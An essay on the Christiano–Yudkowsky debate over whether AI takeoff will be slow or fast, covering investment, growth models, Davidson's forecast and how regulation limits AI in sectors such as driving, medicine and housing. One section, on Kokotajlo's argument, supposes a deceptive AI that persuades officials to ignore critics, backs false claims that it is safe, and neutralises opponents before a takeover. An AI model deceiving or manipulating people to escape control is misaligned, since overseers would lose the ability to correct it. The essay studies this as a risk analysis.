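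Christiano saw AlphaGo as the result of a jump in spending. Zen, an earlier Go program, was mostly the work of one programmer. DeepMind then put a large team and far more money into a neglected problem, and progress sped up, although he thought the improvement still looked more like a few years of ordinary progress. He guessed that Go ratings plotted against spending would look unremarkable. He admitted that he did not know the history in detail, so this was closer to a prediction than an explanation.

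Christiano concluded that a technology is easier to improve when few people have spent money on it, and that people will spend enormous sums on every technology relevant to powerful AI. He therefore expected well-funded projects to have found the easy improvements before powerful AI arrives. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that starts working only after somebody tells its makers about a missing trick. Christiano thought that would happen all the time to individual projects but not to the best ones. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in all previous years combined and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

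In comments under the log, Christiano said he would not be surprised if a company that spends $1 billion a year on a technology went from no profit to $1 billion a year. He would find it crazy if a company spent $1 billion and then earned $100 billion a year, and crazier still if one spent $100 million and took over the world. When Yudkowsky asked whether the rise of humans was such a case, Christiano said nobody had spent any money on research and development. A commenter answered that natural selection also uses up resources to explore possible designs. Christiano agreed that natural selection was similar to research and development in many ways, but said evolution has no actors who think ahead.

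Yudkowsky did not believe that people think ahead as well as Christiano's argument requires. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea that innovators have to believe in "secrets", things that someone could find out but that few people know. Christiano's view, as Yudkowsky understood it, rules out a secret path on which one group spends $1 billion before anyone else has spent $100 million. If investors were that alert, he argued, they would have had mRNA vaccine factories ready before the Covid pandemic. Companies were spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of that size with Google's special AI chips was trying to build anything like it.

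Total spending on "AI" therefore doesn't show that anyone has searched every path thoroughly. 

In a later chat, logged by Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games. He said its reported results, if true, falsified Christiano's view in a part of AI where DeepMind had made a substantial effort. But those results were game scores, and Christiano's argument is about sudden jumps in value. Whether an advance came from a neglected field also depends on how the field is defined, since AlphaGo's field was neglected if it is Go programs but crowded if it is software.

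Yudkowsky did not rule out that decisive AI would come from extending technology that had already made people rich. He found it a little harder to imagine decisive AI coming from an approach that companies were already rushing to profit from. Even then, he said, one company could stay ahead, as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC did while its competitors invested billions. Christiano agreed that this was possible but thought it would be hard to pull ahead of rivals spending hundreds of billions.

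Christiano's premise about investors holds if the decisive system is a bigger or better version of products that companies already sell, since buyers have shown what those are worth, but it fails if the system depends on an idea that few people have funded. Nobody in 2021 could show which would happen. Heavy spending makes an overlooked idea less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### From profit to growth

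Even if every premise about investors holds, the argument also requires a step from capability to profit and another from profit to GDP. Regulation mainly threatens the second step. Yudkowsky expected bureaucracy to block most huge AI profits too, but not in lightly regulated fields such as coding tools. Christiano thought AI companies could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year in revenue fairly smoothly, just by redirecting money that technology companies already spend on research and development, which no regulator has to approve.

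But redirected money adds little to world output. If a company cancels one project to pay for an AI model, the AI seller's revenue rises and another supplier's falls. A company can also profit by taking customers from its competitors. Investors may pay for AI before it earns anything, as Christiano expected. Yudkowsky remarked that the market values of Tesla and Bitcoin had soared without much effect on housing or steel production. Christiano thought steel production would probably stay flat, or even fall, while new manufacturing capacity went into computers.

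The sums involved are also small compared with the world economy, which produced about $100 trillion a year at the time of the chats. AI revenue of $1 trillion a year would equal about 1% of that. Even if each dollar customers spent on AI led to $5 of extra output, world output would rise by only about 5%, spread over the years the revenue took to grow. Christiano pictured Google and its peers growing from a few per cent of the American economy to 10–20% of it, which would be an extraordinary change but still far from doubling world output.

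Christiano's premises therefore support large AI profits before a takeoff much better than they support a four-year doubling of world output. Investors hoping for future profit could redirect money from other spending to fund AI until a decisive system was built, while world growth stayed close to 3%. For growth to speed up first, AI would also have to help people produce far more goods and services in enough industries at once, and governments would have to allow it.

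## Can AI improve smoothly and still leave world growth near trend?

World output can fail the four-year doubling test even if AI improves at a steady rate. The result depends mostly on how fast AI's output grows. Suppose people produce 1 unit of output a year and AI produces *a* units, with *a* multiplying by *g* every year. World output is 1 + *a* this year and 1 + *ga* next year, so it doubles within the year if 1 + *ga* is at least 2(1 + *a*). That first happens when *a* reaches 1/(*g* − 2).

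If AI's output triples every year, the one-year doubling starts at *a* = 1, when AI's output first equals people's, and world output goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier AI produced only 1/81, so world output roughly doubled over those four years. If AI's output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling starts at *a* = 0.125, and AI has added only about 12% to world output over the previous four years.

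| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the one-year doubling starts | Rise in world output over the previous four years | Growth in the last of those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 185% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 33% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.125 | 12% | 11% |

In a reply under *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, Christiano set out the case of threefold growth and pointed out that people's own output grows too, which pushes the four-year rise above a doubling. If people's output grows by 3% a year, the world passes the test as long as AI's output grows less than about 3.2-fold a year. If AI's output grows tenfold a year, world output grows by 3.0%, 3.1%, 4.2% and 14% in successive years and then by 100%, so economists would see one startling year before the doubling.

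The post's author pictured AI's value doubling every year until world GDP went from $100 trillion to $200 trillion in 2033. That can't happen in this model when AI's output grows so slowly, because doubling it adds only as much as AI already produces, which is always less than total world output. World growth would climb towards 100% a year but never reach it.

The model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so each unit of AI output is worth the same however much there is, and that nothing else limits production. Christiano thought the output of general AI was already growing more than threefold a year when he wrote, so taken literally, the model implies a fast takeoff. He expected the real takeoff to be considerably slower. People and AI produce more together than they would separately, for example when AI does short tasks and people manage long projects, so AI should start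 adding to growth earlier. Computers and factories also take time to build, and doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the research. Part of AI's recent growth came from rapidly rising investment, and that rise is harder to sustain once investment reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

One commenter thought people would add too little to AI's work to matter. Christiano also saw some reasons for a faster takeoff. If half of AI's labor goes into AI research, AI could speed up its own progress once it does the work of millions of people, rather than billions. In the model, *g* would start to rise when *a* was around 0.001, far too small to notice in GDP.

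Christiano eventually raised his probability of a fast takeoff to 40–50%, but he put almost all of it on worlds close to the boundary of his test. He thought the most important unknown was how much revenue general AI would earn before it transformed the world. If that revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, he considered a slow takeoff very likely.

### A gradual passage that takes three years

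Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, the source of the 10,000-fold gap in effective compute, also estimated how long AI would take to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to readily automating all of them. "Readily" means that companies could profitably reorganise the work within a year if they made it a priority, and that there is enough computing power to run all the copies needed.

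Davidson first asked how long crossing the gap would take if AI did none of the work. He estimated that better algorithms, better chips and higher spending together raise effective compute about threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. He then let AI do a growing share of the research and raise GDP, which pays for larger training runs. That cut the time to five years. When he ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, the median was about three years. Crossing the gap took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. AI improves continuously throughout the model, without a sudden breakthrough.

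The model also gives a path for world output. These are the median doubling times, with the equivalent rates of steady growth:

| Years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks | World output doubles in | Steady growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3.3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 8.6% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 169% |

If we interpolate between these figures, output rises by a little over 80% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so this path narrowly fails Christiano's test. The calculation is rough because each figure is a median from a different set of runs. But the real path would probably fail by more, because Davidson left out deployment lag and warned that this makes the growth rates too high.

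Davidson's own views about the lag are close to Yudkowsky's. Half of the world's $100 trillion GDP goes to workers, so AI that automates 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year. Davidson expected the time between AI actually adding that much and AI being able to kill everyone to be many years shorter than in his model. He thought it was plausibly negative, meaning that AI would be able to kill everyone while it still added less than a tenth of world output. He expected shorter lags in AI research and chip production, where companies face fewer regulations and don't have to win over distrustful customers.

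The estimate is more than three years old, and some of its assumptions aged quickly. Scott Alexander, reviewing the report in 2023 on his blog Astral Codex Ten, noted that Davidson had investors recognizing AI's potential around 2034, which already seemed far too late. He also suspected that forecasters adjust their many inputs until the answer matches prevailing opinion, although he was less suspicious of the three-year figure because it had no established opinion to match. When he changed the inputs, the date of human-level AI shifted easily, but AI progress still accelerated sharply under most settings. He added that he would worry less about the three years if he were sure that AI couldn't already do 20% of jobs.

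### Why short timelines favour flat GDP

If AI starts to affect the economy only three years before it becomes superhuman, and output grew by 3% in the year before that, growth must average 25% over the three years for output to double in four. With two years it must average 37%, and with one year, 83%. For the economy to grow that fast, companies would have to put each new system to work almost immediately, then replace it with a better one a few months later. So someone who expects superhuman AI very soon has a reason to expect ordinary growth until then, even if they don't share Yudkowsky's views on regulation.

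In Davidson's model, shorter timelines also shorten the passage from merely useful AI to fully general AI. When he lowered the computing power needed for fully general AI, the median date for automating all cognitive tasks moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median passage shrank from 2.9 years to 1.7. If fully general AI needs only a little more effective compute than today's largest systems, the gap between it and merely useful AI can't be large, and developers can cross it quickly by using more of the world's chips for a single training run.

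Christiano thought that people who find a slow takeoff hard to imagine probably have trouble imagining transformative AI in the 2030s rather than the 2020s. He expected it in the 2030s, which left five to ten years for AI's value to grow into the trillions. A nearer date could still fit his view if that growth began some years ago, but it would then have to be visible by now. Ordinary economic growth today is therefore evidence against the combination of a slow takeoff and an early date, though it doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

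### Abrupt doublings in the past

An abrupt acceleration would be unusual but not unprecedented, since AI Impacts searched the historical record and found two. The group used estimates listed on Wikipedia, most of them from DeLong.

The two cases differ in how abrupt they were. Output doubled in the 1,000 years before 3000 BC, after a doubling that took 6,000 years. If the later doubling were sped up to take one year, the earlier one would take six, with growth of about 12% a year. The 6,000-year doubling, during which farming began, was a sharper break from earlier growth. AI Impacts estimated that output would have taken around 45,000 years to double at the pace just before it, and probably longer, so the ratio of doubling times was at least 7.5 to 1. If world output went straight from today's 23-year doubling to a one-year doubling, the ratio would be 23 to 1.

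The start of farming is thus the nearest precedent for growth that stays flat and then jumps, but the length of the 6,000-year doubling is uncertain. If nearly all of that growth came after 8000 BC, output doubled within 4,000 years, and the case that ended in 3000 BC no longer counts.

### How people could lose control before growth speeds up

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, posted in December 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that growth figures may matter less than they seem to, because the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before world growth speeds up noticeably. He thought people would probably lose their influence over an extended period rather than on one day.

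Kokotajlo argued that faster growth and the point of no return each require certain AI abilities, and then some time for those abilities to take effect. The two would arrive together only if they required closely related abilities and took about equally long, and he saw no reason to assume either. He then listed ways the point of no return could come first.

Several of these predictions assume that AI could gain political power at less expense than it could speed up economic growth. New abilities usually appear first in expensive systems. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to cost less than the workers it replaces, but a single AI that advises a political faction could be worth $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is less than 0.0004% of world output. Taking over a government may also be quicker than transforming an economy. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, while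 economic growth requires companies to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. Kokotajlo later added Yudkowsky's argument that red tape could hold AI back until it is powerful enough to get past it.

An AI with bad aims might not have to conquer anything. Kokotajlo thought it might easily persuade those in power to keep ignoring the small group of people who warn about such systems. If the method its developers used to make it safe didn't work, many respected people would already be saying that it had, and the AI would only have to support them. A company or government that dismisses the risk could use weaker AI tools to win the same argument. Persuasion tools could also damage public reasoning so badly that nobody can solve the problems of AI safety in time.

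Kokotajlo also imagined a cold war in which superpowers keep their best AI off the market, and research tools that improve so fast that a dangerous invention arrives before earlier, useful ones have reached customers. If all the important skills are closely related, AI might go quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well. Destroying the world may also be easier than enriching it. Kokotajlo wrote that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could accelerate world growth. When a commenter replied that the states with such weapons are also trying to get richer, he explained that he meant growth of 9% a year or more.

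Kokotajlo did not give probabilities for these routes. He argued correctly that having many of them makes it more likely that at least one will happen, but several depend on AI being extremely persuasive, and all of those would fail if it isn't. He called his arguments inconclusive and accepted that the point of no return might come years after growth speeds up.

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, another version of the essay, answered the objection that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can cause a disaster, so some extra growth should come first. He guessed that speeding up world growth might require AI to automate about 30% of human tasks, and thought those would plausibly include enough for at least one route to the point of no return. This reply is weaker than the rest of the argument because he doesn't explain why the dangerous tasks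 should be among the 30%. Companies will automate profitable tasks, which rarely include manipulating a government.

Matthew Barnett added a point in Kokotajlo's favour in the comments. New technologies usually come well before the productivity growth they cause, and growth can even slow down while companies pay to reorganise. He quoted Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's textbook *The Economics of Growth*, which gives the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer as examples.

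Kokotajlo reviewed the essay about a year later and stood by it, writing that the point of no return would probably come before growth accelerated. He had discussed it with Christiano, who still expected growth to accelerate first. Christiano thought AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, so companies could use them to speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not significantly change his mind. Both positions depend on how long it takes to deploy an AI compared with how long it takes to build a better one.

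Kokotajlo's historical precedent held up less well. He wrote that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and it was already fairly clear whose culture would prevail, even though world output was still close to its ancient trend and didn't accelerate much until about 1850. But a commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that growth had already become extraordinary by 1700. The United Kingdom's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Growth of 0.14% a year from 5000 BC to 1000 AD would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times, but the usual estimates are closer to 50.

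Kokotajlo answered that an observer could have dismissed the early growth as recovery from disasters until about 1700, and that the point of no return had passed by then. But he conceded that the episode supported his view less than he had thought, and that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output.

### Is GDP the wrong yardstick?

Kokotajlo objected more broadly that the four-year test measures the wrong thing. He proposed calling a takeoff slow to the extent that, before the point of no return, people have smaller failures to learn from before a catastrophic one, AI systems are varied rather than all copies of one model, concern is widespread, many projects are competing, and rapid upheaval has made the world strange.

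Kokotajlo described two futures in which his definition of slow takeoff gives a different answer from Christiano's. In one, companies make large profits from AI and everyone is alarmed by it, but new inventions take years to spread. Meanwhile, a deceptive AI neutralises its opponents, and growth then jumps from 3% to 300% a year. Kokotajlo would call this takeoff slow, but it would count as fast under Christiano's four-year test. In the other, a government and a leading company suddenly build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents, but its expense and a shortage of computing power limit growth enough that world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's test, although people had almost no warning.

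Forecasts of GDP are easier to check than forecasts of how strange the world will be, because statisticians already measure GDP. Kokotajlo thought GDP was precisely defined but the wrong thing to measure, and he preferred the right thing even if its definition was imprecise. He agreed that the market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better measure than world GDP, though still not a great one. Investors can raise that value years before customers benefit, so it would respond to AI's prospects without the delays caused by regulation and building factories.

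The same problem affects how people interpret new AI products. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short forum post, describes people who wouldn't count ChatGPT as evidence for a slow takeoff because they had always expected governments to keep AI out of housing and medicine. The post suggests looking for the statistics that would have shown computers replacing typists, which GDP did not reveal.

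## How much of the economy can regulation close to AI?

Yudkowsky's general claim that laws keep new tools out of the economy depends on how much of the economy those laws cover. In September 2021 Shulman tried to estimate that share. He did not accept that regulation blocks every large increase in GDP, and he went through American output industry by industry, looking for places where companies could use AI on a large scale under existing law.

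The table gives his reasons and rough sizes. The growth column uses figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026), the US agency for GDP statistics. It shows how many percentage points each industry added to growth in the first quarter of 2026, when GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. An industry's contribution is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own growth rate, so an industry that makes up 10% of GDP and grows by 4% contributes 0.4 points. The last column gives the usual position in the United States.

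| Sector | Why Shulman thought AI could enter | His rough size | Growth contribution, early 2026 | Who needs a licence or permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Law already allows robotic factories; the cost and skill of robots hold them back | trillions of dollars | 0.64 | neither the AI nor its user |
| Warehouses | Few rules apply; robot software is the limit | hundreds of billions | below zero, for all transport and warehousing | neither |
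| Driving | Regulators were keen to allow cars with humanlike accident rates | hundreds of billions | counted with warehouses | the AI |
| Restaurants, groceries, hotels | AI can take orders and track stock | about $1 trillion | below zero for retail, about zero for food and lodging | neither |
| Software | Almost nobody regulates how programmers write code | nearly $500 billion | 0.69, for the whole information industry | neither |
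| Finance | There is room for AI in sales and management | over $1 trillion | below zero | the person or firm |
| Sales and marketing | Large and fairly unregulated | not given | no separate figure | neither |
| Health care | A licensed professional can pass on a machine's advice | not given | 0.18 | the person, and the AI too if it counts as a medical device |
| Law | As in health care | not given | part of the 0.41 for professional services | the person |
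| Construction | Builders can still do permitted work more efficiently | hundreds of billions | 0.08 | neither, but the building needs a permit |

Driving is the only sector in the table where governments commonly have to approve the AI before it can do the main job. In law and most of medicine, a person holds the licence and may use any tools as long as she answers for the result. In construction, the permit covers the building, whether a person or a machine drew the plans. So regulation of AI itself, taken literally, closes very little of the economy to AI.

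The sectors that need no permission are a minority of the economy, though. American output was about $22 trillion a year when Shulman made his list. If "trillions" for manufacturing means at least two, then manufacturing, shops and restaurants, software and warehouses come to roughly $4 trillion, or a little under a fifth of the total. Adding finance brings the share to more than a fifth. His list also leaves out government, education and most of real estate. If output doubled in all the sectors that need no permission and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by about 20%.

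Shulman did think AI could more than double GDP, but he had much stronger systems in mind. He imagined huge numbers of extremely charismatic chatbots that could sell, do the office work of every sector on the list, and coach people through manual jobs they had never learned. He thought this would be enough even with strong cost disease, the tendency of slow-improving sectors to take a growing share of spending. He also accepted that systems this good would make AI researchers extraordinarily valuable, and that much of the effort would therefore go into an intelligence explosion instead. Before that point, the weaknesses that stop AI from fully automating research would also limit its use in factories and offices. This supports Yudkowsky's argument because it implies that AI able to double GDP would be close to AI able to improve itself.

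The growth figures show which industries were expanding under present rules, but not how much AI contributed. Information and manufacturing together added 1.33 points to growth in early 2026, but these contributions vary too much for one quarter to be a reliable guide. Finance added more than any other private industry in the second quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025), but three quarters later it was among the biggest drags on growth. Information was near the top in both quarters.

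### What the list leaves out

Yudkowsky objected to the reasoning behind Shulman's list, though he did not dispute its entries. He tested that reasoning on early 2020 and suggested it would have led someone to predict a series of events, none of which happened. With so many different regulators in the world, one of them would let companies build mRNA vaccine factories well before American approval. Some of those vaccines would then go to individuals, or to countries such as Israel that were willing to pay high prices, and the results would persuade other governments.

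Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals are in the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy, so they are a bad guide to the rest. Start-ups were already using AI to design drugs, and no regulator had stopped them. He admitted losing an even-odds bet on whether the United States would control the pandemic under Trump. But he had also bet, correctly, that high demand would lead governments to approve and distribute vaccines faster than ever.

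Yudkowsky still saw the list as "an endless list of cheerfully optimistic ingredients" with no instructions for how much disaster to add. He asked for one concrete, average scenario that included the kinds of failures found in history books. Shulman replied that past GDP figures already include a normal amount of insanity and incompetence, since new technologies have always arrived amid bad laws and bad managers, and economies grew anyway. He argued that AI would be incredibly powerful, and that "after a historically typical haircut it's still a lot bigger."

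This answers the charge that Shulman had forgotten about failure, but it doesn't establish how much of the potential gain failure would remove. If AI could raise output by 300% without such failures and people waste nine tenths of that gain, output rises by 30%. If AI could raise output by only 30%, the same waste leaves 3%, too little to notice over a decade. Growth also stayed within its usual range when computers arrived, so losses of a historically typical size removed most of the gain from computers, or at least hid it from the statistics.

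Regulation is also only one source of the waste. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, a list of economic reasons to expect gradual change, includes slow adopters, employees who hate AI and energy shortages alongside regulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes similar obstacles. Small and medium-sized companies employ 60% of the world's workers, and many lack the technical staff, computing equipment or money to fit AI into their work, so AI could reach them late even without any regulatory ban.

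The same review has evidence more favorable to Shulman on software, where he saw almost no rules. Most software developers took up coding assistants within one to four years of their release. But Yudkowsky had also picked coding tools as a likely place for a jump in income, so the speed of adoption there doesn't help decide between the two views.

### Everywhere but the statistics

The economist Eli Dourado published *Heretical thoughts on AI* in January 2023, just over a year after the chats and a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. He analyzed the economy the way Shulman had, but reached a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's. He expected AI to change people's lives and asked whether it might do so without changing the economy. The Nobel laureate Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and Dourado thought this was still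 true. By his account, the smartphone era has been the most stagnant period for American productivity in a century.

He concentrated on four industries because only large ones can move the total:

- Housing is expensive in big cities mainly because of rules on land use, which people settle through local politics. Dourado had once expected the internet to break the hold of estate agents, but they still took nearly 6% of the price of most American homes.
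- In energy, companies already know how to build solar farms, pipelines and power lines, but permits, public opposition and lawsuits delay them for years. Better software does help them find oil and gas or design turbines.
- Transport suffers from decisions that have little to do with technology. The United States banned supersonic flight over land 50 years ago, and the Biden administration opposed cutting the crews of freight trains by even one person.
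- Health care adopts new tools very slowly, and it took a pandemic to bring in modest video consultations.

He made an exception for media, since nobody needs a permit to publish. He expected AI to flood it with newsletters, films and virtual celebrities. But media is perhaps 2% of world output. He already had about a million times more to watch and read than he did as a child with two television channels, and another millionfold increase might not change his life at all.

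Dourado credited the opening of China's economy, rather than computers, for the fast growth in American productivity from 1995 to 2005, but many economists give computers a good part of the credit. If they are right, a digital technology has already raised growth for a decade despite these obstacles, though only by about a percentage point a year, far too little to double output in four years.

Some readers also objected that official figures miss much of what digital technology does. If someone repairs a sink after watching a free video, the sink works, but GDP is lower by what a plumber would have charged. Others pointed out that online meetings had kept parts of the economy open during the pandemic. These objections would explain why growth looked low, but they don't support the prediction that AI will raise measured growth.

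A stronger reply was that one fast-growing industry can speed up economic growth even if the four on Dourado's list don't grow. One reader chose semiconductors, because AI raises demand for chips, which can then do work that people used to do. He estimated that the industry would become the main source of faster growth by about 2040 if it grew by 30% a year, and by about 2030 if it grew by 100% a year. Chip factories need power, which is on Dourado's list, but companies can build the factories wherever governments welcome them.

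Another reader hoped that language models would break the legal deadlock, since they are good at law. The reply was that both sides in a planning dispute can use the same model, and the law favours whoever wants to stop something in most of these disputes. Cheap legal work could as easily lead to more objections as to more houses.

Several readers moved towards Yudkowsky's view of takeoff because of the essay. One of them stressed that slow economic change doesn't make AI safer, since people could underestimate a system that became steadily more capable inside a laboratory while regulation kept its effects on the outside world small.

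### Driverless taxis

Driving is the clearest test of the claim that regulatory approval lags behind what AI can do, because the AI itself needs approval. Yudkowsky's example of approval coming too late was a true self-driving car. Christiano thought such cars would very likely be on the roads in large numbers before anyone built a decisive AI. He said what mattered was whether the company that built that AI could send its improvements to cars that regulators had already approved. This could shorten the deployment lag, since a new kind of car takes years to reach customers, whereas an update to an approved car might take days.

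Shulman thought technology was the main obstacle to driverless cars at the time, since Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, did not yet seem to match human safety and was still lowering its costs. Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities, and Baidu does so in several Chinese ones. Governments in both countries therefore allowed driverless cars before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, as Christiano expected. Yudkowsky had also expected many countries to approve them by 2031, so the approvals do not refute him.

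Permission to run driverless cars comes slowly and one place at a time. In California a company needs approval from the department of motor vehicles to run cars without a driver and from the utilities commission to charge passengers for rides. A single accident can undo years of work. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road. General Motors stopped funding the service a little over a year later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a forecast that driverless technology will still be limited in 2030 because of cultural resistance, infrastructure needs and regulatory pushback.

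Regulation seems likely to delay AI driving by perhaps a decade but not to block it permanently. A delay that long would have nearly the same effect as a ban if takeoff comes by 2030, but would matter little if takeoff comes in the 2040s.

Even full approval of self-driving vehicles would add little to GDP. Shulman valued driving at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If he meant $400 billion, that was about 2% of American output, and machines that did all the driving at half the cost would free about 1% of output for other uses. Taxis account for only a small part of this value, and lorries for a larger part.

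### Medicine

Regulators control medicine by approving treatments and licensing the people who give them, and these two controls obstruct AI in different ways.

Companies can design drugs without permission, but they need approval to sell them. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* gives the example of an AI that produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs. The rate at which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines in the United States would still limit the number of new drugs. Dourado thought cheaper approval would be AI's largest possible contribution to medicine, but he doubted that it would happen. He cited a claim by the health news site STAT that the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 per patient to $500,000. He blamed most of the increase on dysfunction in the industry, and quoted an engineer who had seen trials close up and thought the problems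 were nearly impossible to fix.

The need for approval limits AI less than it first appears to, however. Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If one in ten succeeds, and AI raises that to two in ten by improving the choice of which drugs to test, the number of new drugs doubles with the same number of trials and no change in the law. Administrative work may also be easier to reduce than the time needed to observe patients. If much of a trial's cost goes on paperwork, recruiting patients and checking records, AI could do some of that work, but it can't shorten a two-year wait to see whether patients stay well.

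If takeoff is near, that waiting time matters most. A drug designed by AI this year will normally spend years in trials before anyone can buy it. Medicines that AI invents in the last few years before a takeoff will therefore add almost nothing to output by then, even if every regulator is sensible. The Covid vaccines were an exception, as Shulman bet they would be, but they needed a worldwide emergency to get through trials in under a year.

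Treatment by doctors and nurses is a larger industry than drug-making, and in this case the licence belongs to a person. Shulman suggested that a licensed professional could mechanically pass on an AI's advice and so treat many more people. The gain depends on how much of her time the rules still require. If a consultation takes 20 minutes and she needs only five to check and sign off the AI's work, she can see four times as many patients. If the law or her insurer requires ten minutes with each patient, she can see only twice as many, however good the AI becomes. She might also choose to see the same number and work fewer hours, which would limit the gain for reasons other than licensing.

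On this account, regulation allows AI into medicine but limits how much it can add. A health service that doubled each doctor's output over ten years would do far better than medicine's past record, but it would grow by about 7% a year, well short of the 19% needed to pass the four-year test.

### Housing

Housing is the strongest of Yudkowsky's examples because the law directly limits how many homes can be built. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman said that legal limits on building in cities such as New York and San Francisco push the price of a home to several times its construction cost. Most of the price there pays for land and permission to build, which AI cannot make cheaper.

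Suppose a flat sells for $900,000 and costs $300,000 to build. If AI and robots halve the cost of building, the developer saves $150,000, a sixth of the price. The buyer may get none of that saving. If the city still allows the same number of flats and the same people bid for them, the price stays at $900,000 and the landowner collects the difference. In a town where permits are easy to get and houses sell for little more than they cost to build, the same technology could cut prices by nearly half, and people would build more and larger houses.

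Shulman argued in 2021 that there is still a great deal of money in improving the construction that governments do allow. That is true, but progress would have to come from robots on building sites, and Dourado was sceptical of those too. He had watched Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas do impressive things that resembled construction work, but he thought such expensive machines were an unpromising way to build houses.

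Existing homes matter more for GDP than new ones. GDP includes the rent that tenants pay and an estimate of what owner-occupiers would pay to rent their own homes. This makes real estate one of the largest industries in the American accounts, and it added 0.21 percentage points to growth in early 2026, more than twice as much as construction. An existing house provides about the same shelter with or without AI. Each year's new homes add little to the existing stock, so even if builders doubled the number they finish each year, housing output would take many years to rise much. It would therefore grow slowly for a long time even if every city scrapped its planning rules.

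### One permissive country

All of these obstacles are national or local, so a single government could remove them. For this reason, Christiano doubted that every country would forbid the same things. Yudkowsky answered with the example of closed borders.

Shulman developed Christiano's side of the argument in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said China and Dubai already build whole cities very quickly, so countries differ on construction. The United Arab Emirates has tried to build an economy that does not depend on oil by offering foreign companies a favourable place to work. If advanced AI and robots could make a country a hundred times richer and the United States held back, he thought the Emirates would go ahead. Restrictive countries would then feel pressure to follow, partly because a rival with a much larger economy could dominate them militarily. AI could also help them change by handling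 paperwork and advising officials and voters.

The migration example is a weaker reply to this than it looks. Some economists have estimated that open borders could double world output, so governments are forgoing an enormous gain. But much of that gain would go to the migrants, who can't vote in the countries that turn them away. The gains from an automated factory go to its owners and the local tax office, both of which already have the government's attention.

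Covid vaccines are a closer comparison, and they provide some evidence for each side. Russia approved a vaccine in August 2020, before its large trials had begun and about four months ahead of Britain and the United States. Regulators did not all move together, contrary to what Yudkowsky's example might suggest, but no rich country changed its rules because Russia had gone first.

Shulman's argument is also about a later stage than the one in dispute. He was describing AI that can do nearly everything people do, and a hundredfold gain in income would probably break any consensus among regulators. Yudkowsky would say that by then the takeoff has already happened. The boom that Christiano expects has to start with weaker AI, when countries gain less from loosening their rules and so are under less pressure to do it. If loose rules raise a country's growth from 3% to 5% a year, it is 21% richer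 than its neighbours after ten years, and politicians elsewhere can attribute the gap to other causes. If loose rules raise growth to 20%, the country is 84% richer than its neighbours after four years. One of Dourado's readers made the same point, that bad rules survive when growth is 2 or 3% and would not survive long at 20 or 30%.

Regulatory havens help some industries much more than others. Shulman noted in 2021 that manufacturers can build factories wherever governments are friendly and export what they make. Software and chips can be exported just as easily. But someone who works in San Francisco cannot make use of a flat in Dubai, and an American patient cannot easily see a doctor in Shenzhen. Producers can avoid rules on making goods by moving to permissive countries, but housing, care, schools and local transport remain under the rules of the place where people live.

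The haven would also have to be large to raise world output noticeably. China produces about a sixth of the world's output at market exchange rates. If China grew by 20% a year for four years and everyone else by 3%, world output would rise by just under 30%. For world output to double in that time, China would have to grow by nearly 60% a year. A small country such as the Emirates would need to become many times richer before the world's growth rate changed noticeably, which is one reason Shulman's hundredfold gain matters so much to his argument.

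AI rules currently differ from country to country. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats these differences as a possible barrier to deployment, since a company that sells in many countries has to satisfy the rules of each. It also lists export controls on advanced chips. Those controls limit even a country that allows every use of AI, because it still needs the hardware to run AI systems, and the United States and its partners decide where many of the best chips go.

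## How do slow sectors limit growth when the rest speeds up?

Growth might disappoint even if every government scrapped its permits and licences and let AI do any job it could, because people want many different things at once. A family that gets unlimited free software still wants a home, meals and someone to look after its grandmother, and it will use the money it saves to pay for them.

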